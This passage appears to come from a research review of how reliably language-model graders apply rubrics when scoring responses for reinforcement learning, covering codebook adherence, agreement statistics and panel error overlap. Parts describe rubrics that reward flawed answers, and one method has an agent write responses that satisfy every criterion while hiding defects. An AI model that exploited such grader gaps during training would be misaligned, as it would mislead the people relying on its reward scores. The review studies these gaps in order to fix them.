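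Splitting the criterion also increases grading work, from one call to three if the grader judges one criterion per call. If every criterion in Gunjal and colleagues' medical set split the same way, one pass over the data would take about 7.2 million verdicts instead of 2.4 million. Definitions and examples require no extra calls, but they make each call longer. Several criteria could share a call, although this may affect the verdicts.

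The entry is also less general than the sentence it replaces. Its guidance on timing is useless for amoxicillin, a closely related drug that patients can take with or without food. A grader that applies detailed rules literally can also misjudge a good response that takes a form nobody foresaw. The extra detail is therefore easiest to justify for heavily weighted criteria that have caused disputes in a pilot.

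### Do models follow the written definition?

A detailed entry helps only if the grader applies it, and a language model has already learned meanings for most of the words in it, which it may use instead. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, illustrate this with the word "protest". The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or an issue, while CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy. A model that relies on its general concept of a protest will produce the same labels under both codebooks and be wrong under at least one. A criterion about an "empathetic tone" carries the same risk if the rubric defines empathy in an unusual way.

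Halterman and Keith rewrote three political science codebooks in a format close to MacQueen's, with definitions, clarifications of what does and doesn't belong, and examples where the original had them. The codebooks cover protests in the United States, political violence in Pakistan, and the Manifesto Project's policy categories. They also designed seven tests of whether a model follows a codebook and tried them on the Pakistani data.

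Three basic tests check whether a model returns only labels that exist in the codebook, recognises a definition copied from it word for word, and correctly labels the codebook's own examples. Three of the four models (7 to 12 billion parameters) did well on these. All four were less consistent when Halterman and Keith reversed or shuffled the order of the categories, which should not affect the labels.

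Two harder tests, run on Llama-8B and Mistral-7B, change the labels. One replaces them with neutral names such as LABEL_1. The other swaps the original labels, so that the definition of a riot might appear under "assassination". A model that relies on the definitions should handle both changes, but both models did worse.

The remaining test is the easiest to adapt to reward grading, because it changes an exclusion rule instead of a label. Halterman and Keith added a note saying that a category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the document. The model should reject the category only when both additions are present. To pass, it must answer correctly in all four combinations of original and altered category and document, and both models performed poorly. A team could test a reward grader the same way by adding an arbitrary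 exclusion to a criterion and checking whether the verdict changes only when it should.

Accuracy without further training was also modest. Halterman and Keith measured it with a weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The better model scored 0.65 on protests, 0.57 on political violence and 0.19 on manifestos. The new format raised Llama-8B's score on protests from 0.48 to 0.61 but made almost no difference on manifestos. In one comparison, Mistral-7B scored higher with bare labels than with labels and definitions. Training Mistral-7B on human-coded examples raised its score on political violence from 0.53 to 0.82.

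In preliminary experiments, they also tried asking about one category at a time, as many reward graders do, and found no gain in accuracy. They attribute this to the prompt leaving out the neighbouring categories. For example, a model may label a drone strike an assassination if the prompt doesn't mention the separate category for drone assassinations. Rubric criteria aren't competing labels for the same response, but if a grader is given only one criterion, that criterion's text has to state any boundary with the others.

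### What later studies add

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests in *Codebook LLMs* (journal version 2026), using the same three datasets but attaching every definition to a different label. On the protest data, Mistral-7B followed the new definition in 10.75% of cases and kept the original label in 55.80%. In a smaller test, a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, followed the new definition in 24.5% of cases and kept the original label in 57.0%. On the manifestos, it never followed the new definition.

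Mishra and colleagues' fine-tuning results cast doubt on what the jump from 0.53 to 0.82 shows. They trained two models on each dataset's human labels and repeated the test. Agreement with the original labels rose in all six cases, by 4.63 to 29.44 percentage points, but adherence to the definitions rose reliably in only one. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught Halterman and Keith's models to reproduce earlier coders' decisions rather than to apply a codebook. Similarly, a grader trained on old verdicts might keep applying the old criterion after a team rewrites it.

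Examples in the prompt had a large effect too. When Mishra and colleagues gave every definition a new label but left the old labels on the examples, Mistral-7B's average F1 against the new scheme was no higher than 0.025 on any of the three datasets. When they relabelled the same examples to match, the average F1 rose to between 0.485 and 0.704. Anyone who revises a criterion should check that its examples still fit.

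*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fuller codebook entries help models classify reports of what one political actor did to another. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters received the category names alone, then short definitions, and finally examples and rules for difficult cases. Average F1, with every category weighted equally, rose from 0.457 to 0.574 and then to 0.633. Many of the added rules cover events that could easily be put in the wrong category. For example, promised aid counts as an agreement, and only aid that has been sent counts as aid. Peacekeepers sent to help also count as aid, although their arrival looks like a military mobilisation.

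Even with the fullest codebook, reversing the order of the entries changed 21.2% of the models' predictions on 312 examples, although accuracy barely changed, from 0.619 to 0.625. The models scored very low when the researchers swapped the labels, but the prompts still contained some of the original names, so the models may have received contradictory instructions.

However, *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) reports that models generally follow an explicit definition over what they learned in training when the two conflict. On a mental health task, better definitions brought moderate improvements for every model. Swapping labels is also an extreme test, because no real codebook uses "riot" to mean an assassination, and the models that failed it are far weaker than the best ones now available. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that graders ignore definitions. But a grader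 can reach good accuracy on familiar criteria without reading the definitions closely, so accuracy alone isn't enough to predict how it will treat an unusual criterion.

### How criteria and prompts affect reliability

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, removed parts of the grading prompt to see which ones mattered. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B rated responses from 1 to 5 on a benchmark with handwritten criteria. The researchers sampled five ratings per response and compared the average with human ratings. They also calculated Krippendorff's alpha across the five ratings to measure stability.

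| Prompt | GPT-4o: correlation with people | GPT-4o: alpha | Llama-3.1-70B: correlation with people | Llama-3.1-70B: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.908 | 0.641 | 0.806 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.909 | 0.555 | 0.807 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.921 | 0.581 | 0.824 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.896 | 0.346 | 0.758 |

Removing the criteria reduced agreement with people more than removing the reference answer did, and the weaker model depended more on both. With both removed, GPT-4o agreed much less with people but was still almost as consistent with itself, so its alpha barely changed and a team monitoring only consistency would have missed the drop in agreement.

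Describing only the lowest and highest of the five ratings worked at least as well as describing all five, so defining a 3 may be wasted effort. A met/not-met criterion has no middle ratings, but one clear example on each side of the boundary might similarly provide most of the benefit.

Yamauchi and colleagues also compared ways of getting a rating from the model. For GPT-4o, the average of five sampled ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.666, against 0.635 for a single rating generated without random sampling, but it required five times as many calls. Asking the model to write out its reasoning before rating made almost no difference when the prompt contained criteria and a reference answer. Without the criteria, it raised the correlation from 0.570 to 0.591 and alpha from 0.818 to 0.909, so reasoning seems to compensate a little for a vague prompt.

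### Who should write the criteria

Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, but language models write most training rubrics. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) checked what human revision adds to such rubrics in *RUBAS*. Their method trains models to act safely when they use software tools, and GPT-5.1 writes a rubric for each task. For 200 tasks, people revised these rubrics to correct criteria that were ambiguous, too permissive, inconsistent or unsuited to the tools. The team then scored eight responses per task with the revised rubrics, GPT-5.1's originals and rubrics from two other models.

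The revised rubrics were generally stricter, so the models typically gave credit too easily. GPT-5.1's scores came closest to those from the revised rubrics, with an average difference of about 0.11 on a scale from roughly −1 to 1. The comparison's design favours GPT-5.1, because the human versions started from its drafts. When Loye and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write the rubrics five times, the drafts differed from one another by about 0.12 on a similar measure, so human revision changed the scores about as much as having the model write the rubrics again.

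However, this comparison provides little evidence about training. GRPO learns from the differences between responses to the same task, but the comparison averages the eight responses to each task, so it can't show whether revision changed those differences. An advantage of the study is that ordinary programs check all but one type of criterion, so the differences in its results come mainly from the rubrics and hardly at all from a grader misreading them.

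Rubrics are harder to write without a reference answer. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies rubrics that a model writes from the prompt alone and finds that they often omit a requirement or state it too vaguely. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, so a response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

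Their remedy resembles a pilot cycle without people. One agent writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and another confirms that the defect is real. A third revises the rubric until the bad response loses marks, keeping each criterion to one requirement that a grader can check without outside knowledge. This repeats for up to seven rounds. Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written in one go favoured the better response 70.11% of the time, and the revised ones 77.09%. Revising the rubrics against responses that weren't written to exploit them gave only 72.80%, which suggests that a pilot sample should include deliberately difficult cases. The same model played all these agents, though, so the cycle wouldn't correct a defect that the model can't recognise.

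The choice of model also matters. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (Tamme, Hantel and Schepers, 2026) proposes an eight-step audit for categories that models create. Researchers fix the set of texts, give every model the same sample, have each one write a codebook, and pick one codebook as a shared reference. Every model then codes all the texts several times with both its own codebook and the shared one. The last three steps are to compare the codebooks and the agreement between coders, measure how evenly the models use the categories, and decide which differences would change the conclusions.

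Tamme and colleagues applied the audit to 668 workplace interviews with eight models. The codebooks averaged between 15 and 25 codes, depending on which model wrote them. Each model was fairly consistent with itself when it used its own codebook, with average alphas from 0.76 to 0.92. Alpha between models on the shared codebook was about 0.69, just above Krippendorff's lower cut-off. The researchers had no human codebook for comparison, so they can't say which model wrote the best one. A rubric team could run a similar audit on a few hundred prompts by having several models write criteria for each, then checking whether the resulting rewards rank the same responses first.

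## How far graders agree with people and with each other

Tests of model graders on fixed sets of responses have found agreement ranging from chance level to near perfect. Much of this variation comes from the task, the criterion and the people or models chosen for comparison, so an agreement coefficient means little unless these are known. Some of the evidence comes from labelling tasks that only resemble rubric grading.

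### Repeated runs of one grader

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, tested stability by running three open-weight models three times each with the same prompt and settings. In one task, the models decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its source article, a yes-or-no decision much like judging one rubric criterion. In another, they read a user's conversations with two chatbots and either picked the better chatbot or declared a tie.

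| Grader | Summaries: alpha across three runs | Chatbots: alpha across three runs | Chatbots: alpha with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 | 0.239 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.628 | 0.507 | 0.385 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.788 | 0.563 | 0.426 |

Even Qwen3-32B, the most stable of the three, made the same choice between chatbots in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Agreement between people was also low, with an alpha of 0.478 on the 761 examples that had at least two human ratings. That is not far above Qwen3-32B's agreement with people. The benchmarks contain no repeat ratings by the same person, so we can't tell from them whether models are less stable than people.

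Stability also depended on what the models were rating. When the DeepSeek and Qwen models scored summaries from 1 to 5, their scores were stable for coherence and factual consistency but very unstable for fluency.

Haldar and Hockenmaier report that switching off random sampling makes verdicts less accurate, but their evidence is weak. Balanced accuracy, the average of a grader's success rates on the two classes (guessing scores 50%), fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points on the summaries, no more than the ordinary variation between runs. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised it by 1.2 to 2.5 points but took three times the computation. Not every grader has a low alpha, since GPT-4o reached about 0.9 across five sampled ratings in experiments by Yamauchi and colleagues.

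A grader should also keep its verdict when a response says the same thing in other words. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 300 responses in ten ways, changing the tone, length or order but not the facts. The grader Command-A gave matching verdicts on whether a response was safe 98.4% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.08 because it gave the same answer for almost all versions of all the responses. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts matched less often, 84.8% of the time, but it used both answers and reached an alpha of 0.65. Some rewrites made the advice more cautious, which could justify a different verdict.

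### Different models with the same criteria

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also compared the six graders with each other on six yes-or-no questions about each response. One set had 300 prompts asking for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The other had 56 about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. The study has no gold labels or human ratings, so it measures reproducibility, not accuracy. The table gives the results in English, with percent agreement in brackets.

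| Criterion | Regulated advice and decisions: alpha | Violence and other overt harm: alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Response is safe | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |
| Response is helpful | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
| Model refuses | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
| Response includes warnings | 0.13 (82.2%) | 0.52 (80.6%) |
| Model explains its decision | 0.54 (77.1%) | 0.52 (77.2%) |
| Response is culturally sensitive | 0.19 (85.4%) | 0.03 (53.8%) |

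The graders agreed slightly less than chance would predict on whether responses giving regulated advice were safe. Haiku rated most of these responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other graders rated far fewer of them unsafe. The word "safe" allows both readings. The graders agreed much better on whether a response to a violent prompt was a refusal, which was usually clear from its wording.

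The refusal row also shows why rare categories are a problem in deductive coding, where coders apply categories fixed in advance. Almost none of the responses to the regulated prompts were refusals, so the graders agreed 99.8% of the time but their alpha was only 0.40. Six graders judging 300 responses give 1,800 verdicts. If three graders marked the same response as a refusal and every other verdict was "no", alpha would be 0.40. If a fourth did too, it would be 0.60. A coefficient for a rare category can therefore depend on one verdict, and a larger random sample may add few positive cases. A team would do better to add responses that are likely to meet the criterion and report the results for those responses separately.

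The grading format also affects agreement. In *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three models graded the same responses to prompts with several requirements. When each model judged the whole list in one call without explanation, GPT-5.1 passed 55% of the criteria and GPT-4o passed 80%. When they judged one criterion per call and explained each verdict first, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%, which still left a 12-point difference between graders.

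### Models that agree more than experts

Three language models agreed with each other far more than three human examiners did in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), with an alpha of 0.77 among the models and 0.36 among the examiners. All six scored the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar examination from 0 to 10, working separately from the question, official grading regulation and reference answer. Claude 4.6 Opus, one of the graders, wrote three of the essays.

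Three answers to one question account for nearly all of the difference. Their conclusions were correct, but they didn't cite the section of law that decides the case.

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

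The regulation gives a correct answer 0 to 1 points if its reasoning is unusable and 7 to 8 if its reasoning is good, but it doesn't specify how to treat a missing citation. All three models mentioned the missing citation in every explanation, but they and the examiners differed over how much it mattered. Without these three answers, alpha was 0.79 among the models and 0.73 among the examiners.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues then extended the panel to 26 models. On the three disputed answers, 22 models gave scores close to those of examiners B and C, and three gave scores in between. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to examiner A's scores, averaging 2.33, and it didn't apply A's interpretation consistently.

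The examiners' two-to-one split reveals a gap in the regulation, though it doesn't settle which reading is right. A panel of models alone would largely have hidden that gap, because the three models' alpha on that question was 0.68. The sample is also very small. The 95% interval is −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners' alpha and 0.03 to 0.76 for the difference between the two panels. The study is therefore better evidence that models read an unclear rule the same way than that they grade more reliably than experts.

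### Graders compared with human verdicts

HealthBench, from OpenAI, compares the verdicts of its grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians' verdicts on whether responses met certain criteria. It measures agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71, and it matched physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did in five of the seven themes. By this measure, the grader agrees with physicians about as well as a typical physician does. However, the comparison covers a small set of consensus criteria that recur across many conversations. Most training criteria apply to a single prompt, and no group of physicians has agreed on their wording.

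In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) studied chatbot responses to people with psychosis. They adapted 16 messages from published case descriptions and collected responses from four chatbots. With clinicians' advice, they wrote seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a response validates the user's delusion. Two people without clinical training separately judged all 448 combinations of response and criterion. Their kappa was 0.80 before they discussed their disagreements and reached consensus labels.

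Kappa with that consensus was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi K2. The majority vote of the three models scored 0.74, so adding the two weaker graders to Gemini did not improve agreement. All these figures are below the 0.80 between the two people. The comparison isn't quite fair to the models or the people, because the models were compared with a consensus that incorporates both people's original verdicts, while the people were compared with each other. Clinicians might also have judged some responses differently.

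Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, studied a task closer to reward grading. They took 624 pairs of a claim and its cited source from one long report on 25 topics and planted errors in about 60% of the claims. Eight graders then judged whether each source was relevant to its claim and whether it supported the claim, which gave 1,248 verdicts per grader. To produce the gold labels, six models judged every pair, and a human reviewer checked their verdicts and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed.

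The graders' kappa with the gold labels ranged from 0.32 to 0.64 on relevance and from 0.58 to 0.70 on support. GPT-5-mini had the highest kappa on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 the highest on support. Both were among the six models that proposed the labels, which may have helped them. The human reviewer saw those proposals, so the labels are less independent than blind expert verdicts would be. There was only one human reviewer, so the graders' agreement with the labels can't be compared with agreement between people.

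The study's main accuracy measure, F1 for "met" verdicts, is misleading on relevance because 79.3% of the sources were relevant. A grader that passed every source would score 0.885, higher than six of the eight real graders did, but its kappa would be zero. F1 also distorts comparisons between the two criteria, because only 18.4% of the pairs met the support criterion. GPT-5-mini's F1 was 0.908 on relevance and 0.710 on support, but its kappas were almost equal, at 0.636 and 0.649.

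The graders erred mostly by being too strict. They judged between 42.9% and 72.0% of the sources relevant, always a smaller share than in the gold labels. On support, they wrongly rejected between 18.3% and 47.0% of the pairs that met the criterion. By contrast, in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that rubric graders mostly err by accepting what they should reject. They cite Mahmoud and colleagues, whose weaker grader made false positives on 19.8% of science verdicts and false negatives on 4.4%. Leniency evidently depends on the grader and the criterion, so a team has to measure it for its own grader and criteria.

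### What an average conceals

In the psychosis study, Reese and colleagues calculated kappa separately for each grader and criterion, and it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Part of that range reflects differences between graders, but kappa for the majority vote still ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 across criteria. It was highest on whether the response failed to suggest professional help, which a grader can check by looking for a referral, and lowest on whether the response encouraged or expanded on the delusion. Each criterion had only 64 responses, so these figures are imprecise, but the overall kappa of 0.74 clearly doesn't describe agreement on either of these two criteria.

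Pan and colleagues show a similar contrast between easy and difficult cases. They had four strong models judge whether responses met criteria that people had written or checked for existing benchmarks, and discarded verdicts on which all four immediately agreed. The models then judged each remaining criterion on its own and explained their verdicts. The 2,034 items on which they now agreed formed the easier part of the test. If they still disagreed, two more models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the explanations. The 1,452 items on which these two agreed formed the harder part, and the rest were dropped.

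Four graders took both parts, with the following balanced accuracy:

| Grader | Easier items | Harder items |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |

Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b were nearly equal on the easier items but 12 points apart on the harder ones. Balanced accuracy on the harder items ranged from 55.65% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.81% for o3. Gupta and Joshi say this range covers 18 graders, but that is the total for the easier and harder items combined, and only 12 were tested on the harder ones.

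The Youden index, J, is one minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates, which equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. J was about 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.70 for o3. A J of 0 means that the verdicts carry no information about whether a response meets the criterion.

The top score is open to doubt because o3 helped to set the labels. But Gemini 3 Pro, which was not one of the two deciding models, scored 83.04%, so the range of scores is wide even without o3. Two people checked 160 items from both parts and agreed with only 85.0% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.70, so small differences near the top mean little. Graders also fail more often on the harder items than in ordinary use, because Pan and colleagues selected those items for disagreement. Such items may still have a disproportionate effect on training, because GRPO learns from differences between responses and a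 doubtful case can decide which response gets the higher reward.

Graders also have different weaknesses. On criteria about the order of items in a response, gpt-oss-120b was right 94.7% of the time, its best result for any type of criterion, but GPT-4o was right only 61.3% of the time, its worst. GPT-4o was right 79.0% of the time on tone and 71.2% overall, so its overall accuracy would be a poor guide to how well it would grade a rubric made up mostly of ordering criteria.

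In the citation study, the graders ranked differently on the 378 verdicts that needed a human decision than on the full set. All eight had a lower F1 on relevance for these verdicts. GPT-5-mini fell from 0.908 to 0.832 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.700 to 0.420. On support, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.750 to 0.672, while GPT-5.4-mini rose from 0.671 to 0.780. This rise doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5.4-mini did better on difficult cases, because F1 for "met" verdicts also rises if a larger share of the disputed pairs met the criterion.

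Many of the disputes about relevance came from the wording of the grading prompt, which asked both whether a source was on the same topic and whether it provided "supporting information". The other criterion was meant to measure support. Graders therefore split over sources that covered the right topic but contradicted the claim. Leung and colleagues suggest separating the two criteria more clearly. A pilot of the codebook would also have prompted this change.

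### Why nine graders can be worth two

A panel of graders corrects individual mistakes only if its members make different ones. If three graders are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, and when all three agree, they are wrong 1.5% of the time. If the graders are just as accurate individually, but in 40% of cases all three are right or wrong together and their errors are independent only in the rest, those figures rise to 14.2% and 11.9%.

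Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the errors of nine models from seven developers overlap. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test had 1,000 items, and the gold label for each was the majority answer of 100 people. Kohli scored each model's answers as 1 if wrong and 0 if correct, then calculated the correlation between these scores for each of the 36 pairs of models. The average correlation, $\bar{\phi}$, was 0.391.

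A formula from survey sampling converts this correlation into a number of independent votes. If $k$ graders have equally variable errors, with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}\right]$$

For $n$ independent graders, it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

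$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

If the correlation stayed the same, a larger panel would hardly help. Five graders provide about 1.96 effective votes, and an unlimited number would provide fewer than 2.6. These estimates are based on the assumption that all pairs are equally correlated. The correlations actually ranged from 0.161 to 0.603, but a method without that assumption gave 2.16. The number of effective votes describes how much the average error varies, so it doesn't mean that any two of the models could replace the panel.

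The nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, in which the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. Agreement was more reliable in tests by Pan and colleagues, where four strong models that agreed on a criterion matched the human label 96.6% of the time.

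Ambiguous items could explain some of the shared errors, since a model that disagrees with a narrow human majority isn't necessarily wrong. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer. Kohli also found about two effective votes on a task closer to grading, in which the models chose the better of two responses. Neither task uses a rubric, so the number of effective votes may differ when models judge each criterion separately.

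Choosing models from different developers did little to reduce the overlap. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a panel with the best model from each of the seven developers was worth 1.93 votes. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456. So when explanations make graders agree more with each other, as in the tests by Pan and colleagues, that alone doesn't show that their verdicts have improved.

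People's errors overlapped less than the models' did. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three sentence-labelling datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison is approximate because Kohli drew ten labels per item from the pooled human answers instead of following the same ten people across items.

An agreement coefficient can't show whether models make the same errors. The nine models' errors overlapped heavily, even though their alpha on the main task was only 0.55, below Krippendorff's lower cut-off. A team that saw only this frequent disagreement might conclude that the models were independent. The team would need labels from outside the panel to find the overlap.

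## Why agreement does not establish validity

Labels from outside a panel can reveal errors its members share, but a grader can match all of those labels and still reward the wrong quality. Validity is the degree to which scores capture the quality a team wants to measure, so it depends on how the team uses the scores. For example, a checklist of textbook facts may measure an answer's coverage well but its correctness poorly.

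### Three ways a score can go wrong

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reproduces an answer about how a refrigerator moves heat out of its interior. The rubric lists ten facts that an answer should state. The grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, credited the answer with stating that liquid refrigerant passes through an expansion valve, although the answer never mentions a valve. The answer meets five criteria but received a score of 6. A comparison with correct labels reveals that the grader misapplied a criterion.

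The same answer has a second problem that such a comparison can't reveal: it falsely states that evaporation releases heat into the interior. Haiku rightly gave no credit for the criterion about evaporation, but the checklist has no criterion that penalises false statements, so the answer would have scored the same without that sentence. If an answer stated all ten facts and then added the false sentence, every careful coder would give it 10 out of 10. They would agree perfectly on a score that is wrong as a measure of correctness. Omissions like this from a rubric are one reason rubric-based and rubric-free evaluations can conflict after training.

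The gold labels can also be doubtful. Suppose a parent asks whether a feverish child needs a doctor but doesn't give the child's age, and a criterion reads "recommends urgent care if appropriate". A physician who imagines a newborn might fail a response that suggests rest and fluids, while one who imagines a ten-year-old might pass it. If the gold label comes from only one of them, the test may count a defensible verdict as an error.

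Misapplied criteria and doubtful labels both lower a grader's agreement with the gold labels, so low agreement doesn't show which is the cause. A missing criterion doesn't lower agreement.

Planting responses of known quality is one way to look for a gap between a rubric and its purpose. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) had three models rate explanations of trading decisions from 1 to 5 on six dimensions. The 1,000 ordinary explanations averaged 4.35. Fifty planted explanations that were wordy, confident and wrong received a rightly low average of 1.44. But another fifty that were correct and no longer than 60 tokens averaged only 1.54.

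Chang and colleagues' own data cast doubt on their conclusion that the graders severely penalise brevity. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 84.4% of its ordinary explanations in fewer than 60 tokens, yet its average score was within 0.02 points of those for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3, which rarely or never wrote such short ones. The planted explanations also contained no hedging, and one of the rubric's six dimensions rates how an explanation handles uncertainty, so the graders may have applied the rubric correctly. If they did, the rubric requires more than the researchers meant when they called these explanations correct.

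Agreement among models can also exceed their agreement with people. In an early example, *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) found a kappa of 0.70 between Claude 2.1 and Titan Express, but only 0.41 and 0.35 between these models and human raters. This was the most similar pair of models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed slightly better with people than with Claude 2.1. Models' agreement with people also varies with the type of criterion. In one comparison on cultural questions, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that it was 88% as high as agreement among people for task quality, which graders could largely verify, but only 58% and 66% as high for two subjective rubrics.

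### Statistics that describe the responses

Zhu's main argument concerns reliability statistics that require no gold labels, such as the Kuder–Richardson coefficient KR-20. KR-20 measures internal consistency, or whether responses that meet one yes-or-no criterion also tend to meet the others. It compares the variance of the total scores to the variance expected if the criteria were unrelated. KR-20 is close to 1 when some responses meet nearly every criterion and others nearly none, and close to 0 when meeting one criterion doesn't help predict whether a response meets the rest.

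KR-20 doesn't depend on whether the verdicts are right. A grader that tossed one coin per response and used the result to pass or fail all ten criteria would have a KR-20 of about 1. A perfect grader would have a KR-20 of about 0 if the ten facts occurred independently in the responses.

To test this on real verdicts, Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each question with its own checklist of ten facts. Each answer stated a random selection of those facts, often with a different claim on the same topic in place of a missing one. Zhu therefore knew the correct verdicts from how the answers were built. Haiku returned usable verdicts for 180 answers and was wrong on 4.72% of the criteria. KR-20 was 0.522 on Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 on the error-free verdicts.

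The close match is partly a coincidence. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.470, but Haiku's errors tended to occur in the same answers, which raised it again. The 95% interval for the difference between the two coefficients runs from −0.073 to 0.074.

Zhu's simulation is stronger evidence. With the error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the simulated answers varied more in overall quality. KR-20 can also stay nearly the same when accuracy changes a lot. It was 0.451 with a 10% error rate and 0.457 with a 20% error rate, because the second set of answers was more varied. So if a policy's responses became more alike in quality during training, KR-20 could fall even if the grader's accuracy stayed the same.

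Two other statistics, the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, can be mistaken for the accuracy of a pass-or-fail decision. With a pass mark of five criteria, Haiku's decision was correct for 92.8% of the answers. Its dependability index, a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, was only 0.600. Its Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.812, because that statistic treats the ten criteria as a sample and estimates whether an answer would fall on the same side of the pass mark if judged on the wider set they represent. On the error-free verdicts, the two statistics were 0.543 and 0.781, so they would make even a perfect grader look unreliable.

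Zhu proposes computing each statistic on the gold labels as well as on the grader's verdicts. If the two values are close, the statistic is weak evidence about the grader. Error rates against the gold labels are more informative. Haiku passed 10.4% of unmet criteria and failed 0.1% of met ones, which gives a Youden index of about 0.90. Nearly all its errors were therefore false positives, which the overall error rate of 4.72% doesn't show. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a team could rewrite those first.

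The following table adapts Zhu's guide to choosing a statistic.

| Question | What answers it | What it requires | Misleading substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often is the grader's pass-or-fail decision correct? | Accuracy against gold labels | Gold labels | Dependability index or Livingston–Lewis accuracy |
| Where does the grader err, and in which direction? | False positive and false negative rates for each criterion | Gold labels | One reliability coefficient for the whole rubric |
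| Do the decisions depend on how the grading instruction is worded? | Variation in scores across several wordings | Several versions of the instruction | Agreement between repeated runs with one wording |
| Do the criteria rank responses consistently? | KR-20 | Verdicts only | KR-20 read as a property of the grader |
| Would a response still pass or fail with another sample of criteria? | Livingston–Lewis statistics | Verdicts only | Accuracy against gold labels |

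Zhu tested only one grader, and the answers repeat the checklist's sentences word for word, which makes them easier to grade than ordinary text. The results also omit thirty answers for which the grader's output was unusable. Counting every verdict on those answers as an error would raise the error rate to 18.3%. These limits affect the error rates but not the argument about KR-20, which follows from the coefficient's formula.

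### A blind test of human coders

Most teams can't construct responses with known verdicts, so they get their gold labels from people. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether human coding should be used this way. Three trained coders and five models applied a 72-code codebook to 2,560 messages from teachers' conversations with an AI system. Each message could have several codes, so the paper measured agreement as the number of codes two coders shared divided by the number either had used. Agreement averaged 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models, so by the usual standard the models did much worse.

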